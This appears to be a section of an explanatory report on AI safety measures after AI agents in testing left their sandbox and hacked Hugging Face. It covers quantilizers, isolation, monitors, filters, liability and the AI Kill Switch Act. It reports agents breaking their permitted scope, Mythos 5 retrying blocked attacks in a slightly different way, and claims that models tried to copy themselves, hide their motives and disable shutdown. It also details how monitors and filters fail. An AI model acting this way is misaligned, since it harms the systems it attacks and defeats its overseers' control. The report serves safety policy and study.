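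*Conservative Agency via Attainable Utility Preservation* (Turner, Hadfield-Menell and Tadepalli, 2019) proposes penalizing an agent for any change in how well it could pursue a set of other goals, compared with doing nothing. In small simulated worlds, this penalty made agents avoid damaging side effects even when the researchers generated the other goals at random.

This definition would penalize a hacking agent heavily for taking over a cluster, because the cluster would be useful for almost anything. But it would also penalize the agent for breaking into its permitted target. Someone would still have to write down the scope to exempt that target.

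### Choosing among ordinary actions

Jessica Taylor, then at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, a nonprofit in Berkeley, proposed a method that needs no definition of harm. In *Quantilizers* (2016), she describes an agent that never looks for the best possible action. It works like this:

1. Start with a range of ordinary actions, such as those a competent person might take, and how likely each one is.
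2. Rank them by how well they would serve the goal.
3. Keep the best fraction q, measured by probability, and discard the rest.
4. Pick one of the remaining actions at random, in proportion to its original probability.

If q is 0.1, each action that survives becomes ten times as likely as before, and the others are no longer possible. So no action ever becomes more than 1/q times as likely as it ordinarily is, and

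expected harm ≤ (1/q) × ordinary expected harm.

With q = 0.1, the agent does at most ten times the ordinary amount of harm on average. This is true for any kind of harm, including kinds nobody thought of.

Suppose that ordinary testers leave the scope in one attempt out of 100, with the same chances of success as before (60 percent outside the scope and 5 percent inside). The attempts outside the scope are the most promising, so they are all in the top tenth. The quantilizer therefore leaves the scope 10 percent of the time, which is the worst that the guarantee allows. Its chance of success is 10.5 percent, compared with 5.6 percent for the ordinary testers. An agent that always made the best choice, or a quantilizer with q = 0.01, would succeed 60 percent of the time but leave the scope every time.

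A quantilizer's guarantee depends on how safe the ordinary actions it draws from are. With q = 0.1, it breaks the scope of a job at most ten times as often as the ordinary rate. If careful professionals do so once in 100,000 jobs, the quantilizer does so at most once in 10,000. But if the ordinary actions are those of OpenAI's agents on their message board, where more than 90 percent of the long-standing users joined the attack, the guarantee sets no limit, because ten times that rate is over 100 percent.

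The guarantee also weakens as tasks get longer. An agent that chooses this way separately at each step can multiply the risk by ten each time, so the limit after two steps is a hundred times the ordinary level. To keep the original guarantee, the agent would have to choose its whole plan at once, which is hard in a break-in because each command depends on the result of the last.

### Isolation and monitoring

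The obvious remedy for careless testing is to isolate the test from everything else and check the isolation before each run. Anthropic admits it had relied largely on one layer of defence, the configuration of the test environment. It now asks testers to block internet access by default and, before the real test begins, to have the model look for weaknesses in its own sandbox under close supervision.

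Several barriers are better than one if they fail for different reasons. If an agent has a one in 100 chance of getting past each of two independent barriers, its chance of getting past both is one in 10,000. If both barriers rely on the same software, one flaw may defeat both, and the chance could be as high as one in 100.

Isolation isn't always practical, because some tests need the internet and many useful agents have to work on live systems. A criminal also has no reason to isolate an agent meant to reach other people's computers.

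Monitoring can reduce the danger in some cases where isolation isn't possible. OpenAI believes its current monitors, which read a model's chain of thought, would have alerted its security team more than a day before the agents breached Hugging Face. This estimate is probably optimistic, since the company already knew what the attack looked like.

People also have to act on alarms. Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* (2026) reports that OpenAI missed some signs and didn't act on others. OpenAI now expects staff to pause the activity that triggered a severe alert if they can't establish within 30 minutes that the alert is false.

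False alarms make such rules hard to keep. Anthropic's first review found about one serious case in 47,000 runs. At that rate, a million runs would include about 21 serious cases, and a monitor that wrongly flagged one harmless run in 1,000 would add about 1,000 false alarms, so only about 2 percent of its alarms would be real. People start to dismiss alarms when so few are real. Anthropic found that its reviewers had dismissed correct warnings about flawed training tasks as false positives, which kept those tasks in use for longer.

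A monitor can also block individual actions. Anthropic tested the monitor from Claude Code's automatic mode on its own incidents. The monitor would have blocked 66 percent of Mythos 5's actions and 55 percent of Opus 4.7's during the attacks, but only 7 percent of the research model's, possibly because that run looked much like a normal hacking exercise. When Anthropic replayed the runs with the blocks in place, Opus 4.7 generally stopped attacking the real company, while Mythos 5 often tried to do the same thing in a slightly different way.

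Anthropic's misuse filters would have stopped all three runs almost immediately, because they react to any request to hack. For the same reason, testers switch them off when measuring hacking, so the filters protect the public from hostile customers but don't make these tests safer.

### Keeping strong hacking models from attackers

AI companies can limit who uses their strongest models. Anthropic lets selected partners use Mythos 5 without filters on hacking, while the general public gets Fable 5, which has those filters.

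The filters can fail. According to Roll Call's *AI companies would need ‘kill switch’ under new bipartisan bill* (2026), researchers at Amazon found a way past the filters on Fable 5, and in June 2026 the US Commerce Department put export controls on both models. The controls applied only to foreign nationals, but Anthropic couldn't check its users' nationality in real time, so it cut off everyone's access until the department lifted the controls later that month.

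Access limits also shut out defenders, as that episode shows, and this is the main objection to them. Willison thought the Hugging Face break-in was the strongest argument yet that unequal access to models makes software harder to secure. The limits are also temporary, since open models reach a similar level within months. They still help if defenders use those months to find and fix flaws, so it makes sense to give defenders access first.

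Developers of open models can't withdraw access after release, but they can change what a model learns, for example by leaving material about cyberattacks out of its training data. A model that is good at programming can probably work out much of the missing material, and anyone who downloads the model can train it on that material themselves. The omission also makes the model less useful to defenders as well as attackers. But leaving material out is one of the few measures that still has some effect after a download.

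### Reporting and liability

Outsiders can learn from an incident only if it is disclosed. linch, in *Unreleased OpenAI Models Autonomously Hack HuggingFace*, calls for compulsory logs of untested models, outside auditors and reports of every incident this large. The blogger thinks OpenAI may have disclosed its part only because Hugging Face had gone public. Outsiders can't know whether that is true, and OpenAI discovered its role through its own alert. One report can also uncover other incidents. OpenAI's disclosure led Anthropic to search its own records and find cases it had missed for months.

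The FRONTIER Act, a bill before the US Congress, defines a "critical safety incident" broadly. *Congress moves at tech pace*, a post on the forum LessWrong, lists the definition's four triggers. Three of them require no harm, including a model deceiving its own developer to get around controls, and any loss of control. The writer, who isn't a lawyer, thinks an escape from a sandbox would count. Critics would likely object that such a broad rule could produce so many minor reports that important ones are missed.

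Liability would make developers pay for the damage their agents do. American criminal law is a poor fit for accidental break-ins. In the case of the 1988 Morris worm, the appeals court ruled that prosecutors had to prove that Morris intended the unauthorised access, but not that he intended any damage. Nobody at OpenAI intended unauthorised access, but a victim could still sue for negligence.

Suppose better isolation costs a company $1 million a year and lowers the annual chance of a $50 million break-in from 5 to 1 percent. The isolation is worth buying because it prevents $2 million of expected damage a year. But if the company never has to compensate victims, it has no financial reason to buy it. If the company does have to pay, but victims trace only one break-in in five, the isolation saves it just $400,000 a year on average, which is less than the isolation costs.

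Like the penalty in the earlier example, liability works only if someone detects the harm. The two victims that Anthropic had reached by July hadn't noticed anything, so liability would have little effect without mandatory reporting. It also can't cover a catastrophe that costs more than the company owns, and it hardly deters a thief who is already breaking the law.

### The AI Kill Switch Act

On 23 July 2026, two days after OpenAI admitted its part in the break-in, the Democrat Ted Lieu and the Republican Nathaniel Moran introduced the *AI Kill Switch Act* in the U.S. House of Representatives. It would apply to companies that earn at least $500 million a year from an AI system whose development used more than $100 million of computing. They would have to report serious incidents within 15 days and be able to suspend users' access and shut the system down.

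After such an incident, the Secretary of Homeland Security could order a company to restrict its system or shut it down. The company could ask for reconsideration within 48 hours, which wouldn't suspend the order, and could later go to court. Ignoring an order could cost the company up to $20 million a day.

The bill would probably not have applied to the break-in that its sponsors cite. The Office of Rep. Ted Lieu's *Reps Lieu and Moran Introduce Bill to Require Kill Switch* (2026) presents the bill as a response to OpenAI's incident, but the bill excludes incidents in "red-teaming or other structured testing". HotHardware's *Lawmakers Push AI Kill Switch Bill Following OpenAI Security Breach* points out that this would leave out OpenAI's case entirely. That is arguable, because the bill defines red-teaming as testing in a controlled environment, and the agents had left theirs. The draft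 on Lieu's website is dated 13 July, before Hugging Face disclosed the attack, which may explain why the bill fits the incident poorly.

An off switch wouldn't have helped much, because OpenAI could stop its agents all along but didn't know for 11 days that they had reached the internet again. It can also be hard to find everything that needs switching off. OpenAI reported on 23 July that it had shut down all work involving the research model's family, but it then found another version still running and stopped it on 29 July.

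Future models might also resist a kill switch. Semafor's *US lawmakers propose AI kill switch bill* reports that models have already tried to copy themselves elsewhere, hide their motives and disable the switch. DW's *US floats AI 'kill switch' to stop rogue AI models* (2026) notes that the government would still need private companies to cooperate.

Others worry that the government would have too much power. Charles (2026) objects in *Skynet Panic or Power Grab* that it could shut down AI "on a whim". This overstates the power, because the Secretary would first have to determine that an incident had occurred, choose a proportionate response and report to Congress. But no court would have to approve the order beforehand. TechRepublic's *Congress Moves on AI Kill Switch After OpenAI Security Incident* raises the more practical concern that businesses could suddenly lose a model their work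 depends on.

Lieu replies that the government already shuts models down, and does it badly. The June export controls were a trade measure with no defined thresholds and no option between inaction and a worldwide shutdown. He has a point, because the bill allows smaller steps, such as slowing a system down or disabling one of its abilities.

The "AI Kill Switch" bill would do least about people who attack with downloaded models. In Office of Rep. Ted Lieu's *‘AI Kill Switch’ bill needs to be passed this year* (2026), Lieu says that the bill as written wouldn't affect open-weight models. He calls them "a difficult problem" because people can change whatever they want in such a model once a company has released it.
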